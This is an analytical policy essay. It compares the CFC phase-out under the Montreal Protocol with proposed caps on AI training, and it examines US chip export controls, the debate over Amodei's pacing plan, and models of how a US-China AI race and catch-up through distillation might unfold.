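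Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to profit from a global limit on CFCs. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity that many companies could make, while the substitutes required difficult engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so only a few large producers could compete. A global limit would force customers to accept the substitutes' higher prices. DuPont gave a different explanation. It announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, less than a week after a scientific panel confirmed that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and one of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Earlier that month, its chairman had told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts.

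Scientific evidence and expected profit could both have influenced DuPont's decision. The panel's report explains the timing in 1988, but DuPont had already turned towards substitutes in 1986, so the lack of talk about money during one week in 1988 is weak evidence of its earlier motives. But DuPont did not act as if it was rushing customers towards a new product. It preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years to the ten that EPA wanted, and it had neglected its research on substitutes for years. More likely, DuPont expected regulation and chose the version it could profit from most. Some observers also suspected that it wanted to replace CFCs because its patents had run out. DuPont officials denied this, and *Ethics of Du Pont’s CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) dates the expiry of the CFC patents to the 1940s, which makes it a poor explanation for a decision in 1986.

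DuPont gained less than it had hoped. It lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business when electronics companies abandoned CFC-113. The company had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, but Congress soon limited those too.

The way the US government divided up the remaining production also made money for producers. EPA allocated all the production quotas to domestic companies that already made CFCs, and they could charge more as supply shrank. EPA estimated that customers would pay them an extra $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000. This could reward producers for holding back substitutes. On EPA's pessimistic assumptions, a two-year delay would raise these payments by over $10 billion. Congress recovered some of the money with a windfall profits tax.

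Producers have continued to support limits on old chemicals while promoting new ones. Courthouse News reports that a refrigeration trade group and 35 other industry and environmental organisations petitioned the EPA to phase down HFCs. Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in next-generation refrigerants. Its chief executive met the head of the EPA in 2017 to promote them and, according to The Intercept (2018), to hold off options that were better for the environment.

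### The price of asthma inhalers

The exemption for inhalers was meant to last until patients had acceptable alternatives. *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols* lists an inhaler for albuterol, a drug that relieves asthma attacks, with an HFA propellant as early as 1996. HFA does not harm ozone, but patients could still buy cheap generic albuterol inhalers that used CFCs. In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would ban these CFC inhalers by the end of 2008.

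*The Impact of the US Food and Drug Administration Chlorofluorocarbon Ban* (Jena, Ho and colleagues, 2015) uses data on more than 140,000 privately insured people in 77 health plans from 2004 to 2010. Patients' average out-of-pocket cost per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 immediately after the ban, according to HealthDay's *Chlorofluorocarbon Ban Tied to Sharp Rise in Inhaler Cost* (2015). The Hospitalist's *Ban made inhalers ‘expensive,’ ‘unaffordable’* puts the increase at 81%. Patients used slightly less albuterol, but hospital admissions and emergency visits did not rise.

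The study probably understates the burden on poorer patients because it left out people without insurance, who had to pay the full price. Editors of the journal that published the study wrote that companies had raised that price from about $13 for a generic inhaler to more than $50 (OINDPnews' *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA* (2015)). Insurers paid part of the increase for insured patients.

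The FDA's ban on CFC asthma inhalers did much of its harm by reducing competition. RAPS's *FDA Ban on CFCs in Asthma Inhalers Raised Costs* explains that the ban almost eliminated generic albuterol inhalers, and that none of the new HFA inhalers had a generic version when the study appeared. The environmental gain was small. Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket* cites an estimate that inhalers had released less than a thousandth of all CFC emissions. The FDA could have waited for generic versions of the new inhalers with little harm to the ozone layer, though companies would then have had less reason to develop them.

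### Comparing CFCs with AI training

A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage no matter who makes it or when, so inspectors can test a sample and know whether the treaty covers it. But a compute cap has to fall as training methods improve. The Montreal Protocol did have to expand because companies chose new chemicals, but scientists could then measure the effects of those chemicals.

Partial cuts may also be less effective for AI training than they were for CFCs. Ozone loss depends on how much chlorine builds up in the atmosphere, so halving CFC production reduced the damage even before anyone agreed on a complete ban. If one sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe, halving the number of large training runs might leave most of the danger in place.

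In 1987 no company could replace every use of CFCs, but chemists knew which families of chemicals to try, and the industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years. No one can give a similar estimate for a model that has a frontier model's useful abilities without its dangerous ones. Existing models, smaller new models and models with safeguards can each replace part of what a new frontier model would offer. They may be enough for an office that needs help with routine letters, but not for a company that hopes a better model will discover drugs.

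The Montreal Protocol also encouraged research on alternatives and exempted this research from its limits on trading technology with countries outside the treaty. The MIRI draft would restrict much of the research that could produce better AI without a larger training run.

DuPont could have lost its whole CFC business and survived, because it also made nylon, Lycra and many other products. It had nearly a quarter of world CFC capacity in the mid-1970s, a share that would be worth roughly $250 million a year in a market of about $1 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, depend on selling access to their models. Google and Meta are closer to DuPont's position because most of their income comes from advertising.

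Maxwell and Briscoe stress that the cost of replacing CFCs was spread thinly across many users, while a few powerful producers expected to gain. A training cap would instead concentrate large losses on a few powerful producers. That is much closer to how Maxwell and Briscoe describe climate policy, and they thought the politics of the ozone treaty were a poor guide to it.

**Mutual gain and rivalry.** EPA's estimate for action by the United States alone helps to show why countries could agree on CFCs. Let b be the benefit to a country of stopping by itself, c its economic cost and a the value of the advantage it gives to rivals. Stopping alone makes sense if

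b > c + a.

Acting alone to cut CFCs would have cost the United States $21 billion and brought it $1,373 billion in benefits, so it had reason to act even if no other country joined. The treaty raised the benefit to $3,575 billion. A country also had little to gain over its rivals by continuing to make CFCs. DuPont wanted assurance that the treaty would not favour its European competitors, but making more refrigerants would not have given a country military superiority.

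For AI, b could be small if a rival went on to train an equally dangerous model, and a could be very large. Finke assumes that US models are about seven months ahead of China's. On that assumption, if the United States stopped alone and China kept its pace, China would catch up within a year. An agreement that stopped both countries would make b larger and a smaller, but only if each could trust that the other had stopped. A secret CFC plant would have destroyed some of the ozone that protected other countries, whereas a secret training run could give a state the advantage its rivals had given up.

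Governments also planned to end CFC production for good. Finke surveyed treaties including the Montreal Protocol and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most proposals for limiting AI are meant to let training resume one day, so the people who write them have to decide what would count as safe enough. Companies and investors would try to influence that decision the whole time the limits were in force.

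### Lessons for a limit on training

The size of an industry is a poor measure of what a limit on it will cost. In 1975 DuPont counted everything connected with CFCs, and an opponent of a training cap could make the same mistake by counting the whole AI economy. A supporter would also be wrong to infer from the ozone case that the cost must be small. CFCs were cheap to replace because refrigerator makers would accept anything that kept a refrigerator cold. Buyers of AI will be harder to satisfy if training dependence is high.

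A credible limit can speed up the search for alternatives. DuPont dropped its research on substitutes when the threat of regulation faded and resumed it when the threat returned. If AI developers expected a cap within a few years, they might likewise work harder on models without dangerous knowledge, or on getting more from existing models. They might also rush to finish their largest training runs before the cap began. CFC makers had less to gain from stockpiling, because customers used the chemicals up, whereas a finished model can serve customers for years.

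Governments should also decide in advance who keeps the profits from scarcity. A cap would protect the owners of the best existing models from newer competitors, much as quotas protected existing CFC producers. EPA concluded that adding a fee to the quotas would remove the incentive to delay substitutes. A government that issued a limited number of training licences could charge for them or auction them, and watch for price increases like the one that followed the inhaler ban.

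The treaty's regular expert reviews and binding votes would be useful for AI, but its timetable would be too slow. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, the amount needed would fall 81-fold in the four years that the Montreal Protocol allows between reviews.

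## Do US chip export controls protect security or contain a rival's industry?

US export controls on AI chips restrict what Chinese companies can buy but leave American developers free to train models of any size. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade bans by accepting the same limits as everyone else, but China has no such way to escape the chip controls. The US government defends the controls as protection against Chinese weapons programmes, while China's government calls them an abuse of export rules to preserve American dominance in technology. China would judge any American proposal for a training cap partly by how the United States has used these controls.

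### How the rules classify a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

A chip can usually process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by the number of bits makes the figures easier to compare. Nvidia's H20, for example, performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2,368.

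The bureau also divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres to get its performance density. Without this second test, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several small ones. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each match one with a TPP of 4,800. But if each small chip has an area of 250 square millimetres, its performance density is 6.4, high enough that each one needs a licence.

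The table lists the classes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) as they applied to sales to China.

| Type of chip | Threshold | Rule for sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chip, upper class | TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 | Licence, with refusal as the default |
| Data-centre chip, lower class | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to the bureau, which has 25 days to object |
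| Other chips, such as those for gaming | TPP of at least 4,800 | The same notice |
| Other chips | TPP below 4,800 | No licence under these rules |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. With a density of about 2.9, it fell just short of both tests for the lower class, so Nvidia could sell it to China freely.

The rules also depend on who is buying. By default, the US refuses export licenses for sales to China and to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere, but grants them for most other countries on the list. Related rules cover chips that foreign factories make with US technology, so a Chinese company can't avoid the controls by ordering from Taiwan.

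### From a military rule to a share of sales

On October 7, 2022, the bureau restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. It also restricted the help Americans could give to advanced chipmaking there. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), the stated target was chips "used in military applications".

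Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that exchanged data more slowly but computed almost as fast. A year later the bureau concluded that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it set the thresholds in the table to include them. It also required licences for exports to more countries, because Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

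In December 2024 the bureau expanded its controls on chipmaking with two rules aimed at China's ability to produce advanced chips, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024). The rules extended US control over equipment from other countries and restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It would also have controlled the export of parameters from closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the withdrawal also removed the control on parameters. That control was the part of the chip rules that most resembled a compute threshold for training.

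Policy on sales to China changed direction several times in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The bureau then began reviewing applications for chips of that class case by case instead of refusing them by default. The H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, more than three times the 2023 threshold for the upper class of chips.

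### Renting chips outside China

Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they couldn't buy. A developer in Beijing could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without bringing any into China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. In November 2026 the bureau restricted this kind of remote access too. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits.

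Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator may also need one for chips it already owns if it starts renting them to such customers. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

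The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Even at full rated speed, 750 H100s would take more than 20 years to repeat Grok 4's training run, so the rule covers far more than frontier training. But it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays.

The bureau also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a high risk that buyers there would pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports an exception for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The US government can supervise American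 companies more closely, but the exception also gives them a commercial advantage.

The rule took effect on November 19. In December 2026, operators already serving Chinese companies were still within the 90-day period for obtaining a licence, and the bureau was accepting comments until January.

### Weapons, surveillance and time

The 2023 rule lists many military uses for advanced AI, including weapons design, battlefield planning, missile guidance and cyberattacks. The bureau also cites China's use of advanced technology against Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang.

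One commenter objected that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips made in China. The bureau conceded that some weapons may not need the best chips, but argued that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do. That is a reasonable argument for refusing a weapons laboratory, but it doesn't explain why a company that runs a shopping assistant should be refused too.

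The bureau's explanation is military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces. A seller often can't tell whether a civilian buyer will let the army use its chips, and the same chip can run a customer service chatbot or simulate a warhead. If the government can't separate the two uses, it has to either accept some military risk or refuse many harmless buyers.

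The controls may also give American developers more time to make their models safe before a Chinese competitor catches up. Suppose a Chinese developer's computing power grows fourfold a year and it suddenly loses a quarter of its chips. The loss sets it back by

log(1 / 0.75) / log(4) = 0.21 years,

or about two and a half months. Slower growth would matter more in the long run. If its computing power grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, the developer would have only 42% as much after three years as it would have had otherwise. But the controls don't require American developers to spend the extra time on safety, and they could use it to extend their lead instead.

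### The aim of the largest possible lead

The US government's stated aims went beyond weapons from the start. Three weeks before the first rule, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) described advances in computing as "new sources of economic growth" and a driver of military modernisation. A comment printed in the 2023 rule quotes Sullivan as saying the US should abandon its old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and seek "as large a lead as possible". The bureau replied that its controls were consistent with the policy he had described.

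A government that wants to deny China a particular weapon can decide which chips are harmless and leave them unrestricted, but one that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to tighten the rules whenever China's technology improves, even if the improvement is purely commercial. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) described the first controls as a new approach to "technology containment".

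US law makes the two aims harder to separate because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 treats American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as part of national security. By that definition, a Chinese company that overtakes an American one can be a security problem even if it never works with China's military. A technological lead itself also has military value, because an air force, for example, needs better aircraft than its opponent's.

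The bureau says the controls "were not implemented as protective trade measures", and the exemptions support this. The 2023 rule spared most gaming chips and telecoms equipment, and the bureau said it did not mean to affect China's production of older types of chip. A government that wanted to cripple the whole Chinese electronics industry would have had little reason to leave those out. Protection also usually increases domestic producers' sales, but Nvidia has lost customers because of these controls. American AI developers benefit more clearly, because their Chinese competitors have less computing power.

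Allowing H20 and H200 sales to China in return for payments to the US government fits neither the security aim nor the containment aim. If an H200 can help design a hypersonic missile, giving the government a quarter of the price doesn't make the chip less dangerous. Selling it also makes little sense if the goal is to hold back Chinese AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave another reason for the sales in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology. That may be a sensible commercial strategy, but it suggests that the restriction was negotiable.

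### How much computing power China lost

China obtained a lot of computing power despite the controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented overseas chips provided nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. In October 2026, the institute estimated that the rented share could reach about a third by the end of 2027.

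A researcher cited in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) divides the computing power inside China into three roughly equal parts: Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggled chips. The other estimate is closer to this once chips abroad are excluded. If a quarter of China's total supply is abroad, smuggled chips make up about 27% of the supply inside the country. Both estimates rely on guesses about smuggling, which seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025. The later decline may mean that enforcement improved, or that smugglers got better at hiding shipments.

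Until the November rule, Chinese developers were only about six months behind American ones. The controls didn't keep China away from the frontier, but no one can observe how close it would have come without them.

Tencent's response to the new rule is useful evidence about training caps because the company separated training from inference. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably slow work on the company's next model. But The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* reports that Tencent expects little effect on its cloud business, which mainly runs inference and can use Chinese chips to do so. Supporters of a training cap predict the same pattern of slower progress and uninterrupted service. The evidence is thin, though,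 because Tencent spoke days after the announcement and had reason to reassure investors.

Alibaba was less optimistic. It had just reported a 53% rise in quarterly revenue from AI cloud and computing services, but warned that cloud growth would slow over the coming year and return to its previous pace only in 2028. It plans to train its next model on Chinese chips.

Tencent can earn money from games while it waits for chips, but a smaller developer may run out of cash before it finishes its next model. Z.ai is behind schedule with its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI has warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Neither company is profitable, and both need new models to attract investors.

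### Separating US limits from China's own

Some of China's chip shortage results from Beijing's own decisions. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. In 2026 China in effect blocked imports of the H200, which the US government had approved, to make companies use Chinese chips instead. Nvidia now says it has stopped shipping the H200 to China.

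Suppose a Chinese company wants 100 H200s. The United States licenses 60, and Chinese officials let in ten. The company is 90 chips short, but US controls account for only 40 of them. If the United States stops issuing licences, the shortage rises by only ten, although the US rule would now block all 100 by itself. Attributing the whole shortage to either government overstates that government's effect.

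The delays reported in November 2026 are better evidence about US policy than the lack of H200s, because Chinese companies were still renting chips abroad when the United States intervened. Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge after the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, mainly for stock and orders it could no longer use. The H20 and H200 sales it lost later should not all be attributed to US controls, because China was turning those chips away.

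The two policies also influence each other. Beijing has more reason to discourage purchases of American chips if Washington might cut off the supply at any time. But China was promoting its own chip industry years before the first US rule, so it might have restricted some imports anyway.

### Chinese chips and countermeasures

US controls have increased demand for Chinese chips. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* cites unnamed sources who say Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. If the budget were 30 billion yuan, half would be about $2.2 billion from a single customer. The companies had not settled the amounts because they didn't know how strictly the United States would enforce its rule.

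Chinese factories can't meet that demand yet. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the units it makes are usable. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories run by Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC.

The controls are therefore likely to slow Chinese AI in the next few years, but they could strengthen Chinese chipmaking later. Lau expects them to speed up its development, as do analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The bureau recognised this risk in 2023, when it told a commenter that it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China could not yet make, and that it would adjust them as Chinese suppliers improved. Chinese chipmakers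 that succeed may therefore face further restrictions.

China has answered with export controls of its own. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In December 2024, a day after the United States extended its chip rules, China banned their export to the United States, but it later suspended the ban during a trade truce. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research thinks China could respond to the November rule by restricting rare earths, whose processing it dominates, or by sanctioning companies that depend on Chinese suppliers. China has also challenged the US controls at the World Trade Organization.

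### Which parts fit which explanation

| Feature of the controls | Better fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for most gaming chips, telecoms equipment and recommender systems | Security | They spare civilian markets with less military value |
| Rules on resale, subsidiaries and rented chips | Both | Neither aim works if buyers can easily avoid the controls |
| Refusal by default for civilian data centres | Both | Military use is hard to rule out, but most harm falls on ordinary companies |
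| Limits on chipmaking equipment and memory | Both | They limit military supply and the growth of a competing industry |
| The largest possible lead as a goal | Containment | It gives no level at which the restrictions are sufficient |
| Easier licensing for US companies in third countries | Containment, in part | It helps with supervision but favours American cloud companies |
| H20 and H200 sales for a share of revenue | Neither | The payment does not reduce the danger, and the sale helps the rival |

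The record best fits the view that the US government is pursuing security by containing one part of China's economy. The government gives specific military reasons for the controls, and nothing suggests that these are merely a pretext. But it has decided that it cannot keep advanced AI from the Chinese army without also keeping it from Chinese companies. The motive makes little practical difference to a company that loses its chips. The revenue deals weaken the security argument more than the restrictions do, because they suggest that the government was willing to accept the danger in exchange for money.

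### Why China would doubt a safety proposal

Each time Chinese companies found a legal alternative, the United States eventually restricted it. It restricted slower versions of Nvidia's chips in 2023, the H20 in 2025 and rented chips in 2026. American officials can reasonably call this closing loopholes, but a Chinese negotiator could just as reasonably expect further demands to follow a training cap, particularly since a cap has to tighten as algorithms improve.

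China also can't be sure who decides US policy or how long a decision will last. The bureau's announcement of the November rule describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Within five months, the H20 went from unrestricted to restricted to permitted for a fee.

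Those now calling for pacing have also linked it to the chip controls. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing together with tighter export controls that would keep democracies' lead "as large as possible", according to The Brussels Times. Sullivan had used nearly the same words about American technology policy four years earlier. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering.

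A simple calculation shows how such a record makes a sincere proposal less persuasive. Suppose the United States offers to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres as part of a training cap. Beijing thinks a government worried about catastrophe would make this offer with a probability of 40%, and one that only wanted to contain China would do so with a probability of 10%. If Beijing had previously considered the two motives equally likely, the offer would raise its belief in the safety motive to

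0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 80%.

If years of chip controls had already reduced that belief to 20%, the same offer would raise it only to 50%. The United States would then have to offer something that a government bent on containment would be even less willing to give, such as lifting some of the chip controls.

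## Would a limit on training lock in the countries that lead?

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the best-known American plan for slowing AI. In it, he asks for tighter chip controls and does not offer to lift any. The plan soon drew criticism from Chinese commentators, who said a slowdown was meant to keep China behind, and from American politicians, who said a halt would let China take the lead.

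### A slowdown as long as the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors, so it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The attack on Hugging Face in July convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make them safer.

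His plan has three steps, and training would continue through all of them. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

Amodei says the United States can pace AI development without losing its lead. According to the summary of his argument in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. For example, if the lead is seven months and American companies take 24 months over work they could have done in 18, they use up six months of that lead.

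A longer delay requires a longer lead, so Amodei also wants to slow China down. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asks Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment. *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* (NDTV) reports that he wants action against chip smuggling and unauthorised distillation. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (Sputnik, 2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

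In this plan, the controls on China give American developers the extra months they would use for safety work. Amodei can therefore call the two halves of the plan consistent, while a Chinese official can read the same essay as a request that China accept a disadvantage so that American developers can be cautious. Anthropic says a large lead would improve safety by avoiding a "neck-and-neck" race, but that reason offers China nothing either.

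In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He still wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told NDTV that if the United States wants cooperation, China would like it to remove such controls.

### Replies from Beijing and Washington

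China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, first replied that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He was more conciliatory the next day. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", wanted the United Nations to play the main role, and said that no country or company could find a solution alone.

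The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also took the danger seriously, calling for closer supervision of data, algorithms and computing infrastructure, according to Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026). The Chinese government's public objection is therefore to American control of the rules, which leaves room for an agreement that China helps to write.

State media were harsher. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Chinese experts who think the American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicts that no company will slow down. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September is a small counterexample. The claim that both sides want to contain China is hard to test, because the experts treat both racing ahead and slowing down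 as evidence for it.

Researchers at Chinese companies made a more specific complaint. In a post quoted by Exame (2026), Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote that people who already have resources can wait out a pause, but people still building their careers cannot. He feared that a general pause would shut newer companies out of the frontier before they could compete. He posted this the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so he was responding to the wider calls for a slowdown, not to the essay's chip controls. His objection would apply even to a pause with no measures against China.

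Qi reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable but also thought the country must stay ahead. President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins everything. Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

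### How the same limit can look like a loss to both

Some of this disagreement arises because people are picturing different limits. American critics usually imagine that the United States stops and China carries on, whereas Zhang imagines that everyone stops while American companies are ahead. But even if both governments had the same treaty in mind, each could expect to lose from it.

A cap on training would forbid the runs that only a country with many chips can carry out, so the United States would lose the use of its larger stock for training, while China would lose the chance to overtake. Suppose American officials think their country has an 80% chance of winning a race, and Chinese officials think China has a 40% chance. Suppose also that both sides think a cap, by freezing their current positions, would give the United States 65% of the prize and China 35%. Each would get less than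 it expects from racing, and because those expectations add up to 120%, no division of the prize could satisfy both.

The danger of the race can change that result. If a catastrophe would destroy the prize, each side has to multiply its share by the chance of avoiding one. With a 25% risk of catastrophe in a race and 5% under a cap, the United States compares

0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 with 0.95 × 0.65 = 0.62,

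and China compares 0.30 with 0.33, so both gain from the cap. With a 10% risk in the race, both prefer to race. Someone who attributes the safety warnings to "very negative forces", as Trump did, will put the risk low and see mainly the lost lead.

The level of the cap also affects who loses. A low cap, as in the MIRI draft, would let American companies keep their far larger models while forbidding anyone else to train models that large. A cap at the size of the largest run so far would stop the leader at once and let others catch up. That would be fairer to followers, but more countries would then own models at the level that worried governments into imposing a cap.

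A cap would freeze the lead in model quality, but not the lead in using AI. Bauschard points out that the United States could have the best model while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. If neither country could train a better model, competition would move towards adoption and manufacturing, and a lead in models might matter less each year. Bauschard also cites a warning that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought a lasting American advantage was close. If that warning is right, a policy of widening the American lead would also be dangerous.

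### What Chinese developers gain from following

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so an American delay would leave them less to learn from, and each month of delay would shorten the lead by less than a month.

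ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated in December 2026 that China was six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. It calls following closely "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind someone else. A follower can draft through distillation, by copying methods that others have proven, by stealing secrets, or by waiting a few months and buying training data and practice tasks for a fraction of the original price.

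In a fairly direct comparison, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Brookings puts the gap at several months or more. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months first, so ChinaTalk estimates that the true gap is about two months longer.

The second figure rests on many more assumptions. It builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), which estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute calculates from the past relationship between computing power and capability that this advantage should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's published experiments with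 distilling its R1 model, that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months.

A rough check gives a similar result. If the compute in frontier runs grows fivefold a year and algorithmic progress is threefold, the two together are worth a 15-fold increase each year. A 16-fold advantage then equals

log(16) / log(15) = 1.02 years,

or a little over 12 months. The same formula shows why giving up some computing power might cost less than it seems. If American companies gave up half of theirs, they would lose log(2) / log(15) years of their lead, or about three months.

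How much China gains from following is much less certain than the size of the gap. If superior computing power gave a lead of only ten months, the observed gap of 6.5 months would mean that following recovers 3.5 months, about half of the institute's figure. Chinese developers might also have narrowed the gap by using their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this, because companies with more chips can run more experiments, and good ideas spread in both directions.

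ChinaTalk applies its estimates to two kinds of slowdown. If the United States restricted its companies' computing power or their use of AI in research, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. If American companies held each new model back for six more months of safety tests, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the true gap might stay the same or even widen. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need to wait for an agreement with China before regulating its own companies.

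That conclusion is weaker if Chinese developers are already losing access to American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Developers who have learned to manage without American models would slow down less when American companies slowed down. But Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the safeguards, and customers can still see the actions a model takes when they use it for programming.

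### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Catching up with a leader that has stopped advancing can take longer than the lead suggests, because the follower has less left to copy as the gap shrinks. Suppose a follower is 60 points behind and at first gains ten points a month, two from its own research and eight from copying. By the time it is 30 points behind, copying adds only four points a month. Closing the whole gap takes about twelve months, compared with six if the follower had kept up its initial speed.

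Gan (2026) builds the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* on this idea. In the model, a follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops. Both numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Together they imply, under the model, that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. Gan did not measure this share.

With these inputs, a leader that devotes half its computing power to research on more capable models at full speed could cut that share to less than 1% without being overtaken. But if the leader obeys a monthly limit on risk while the follower races, Gan finds that the probability of a global catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down late, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. He has less reason than ChinaTalk to expect that rules for American companies alone would be safe.

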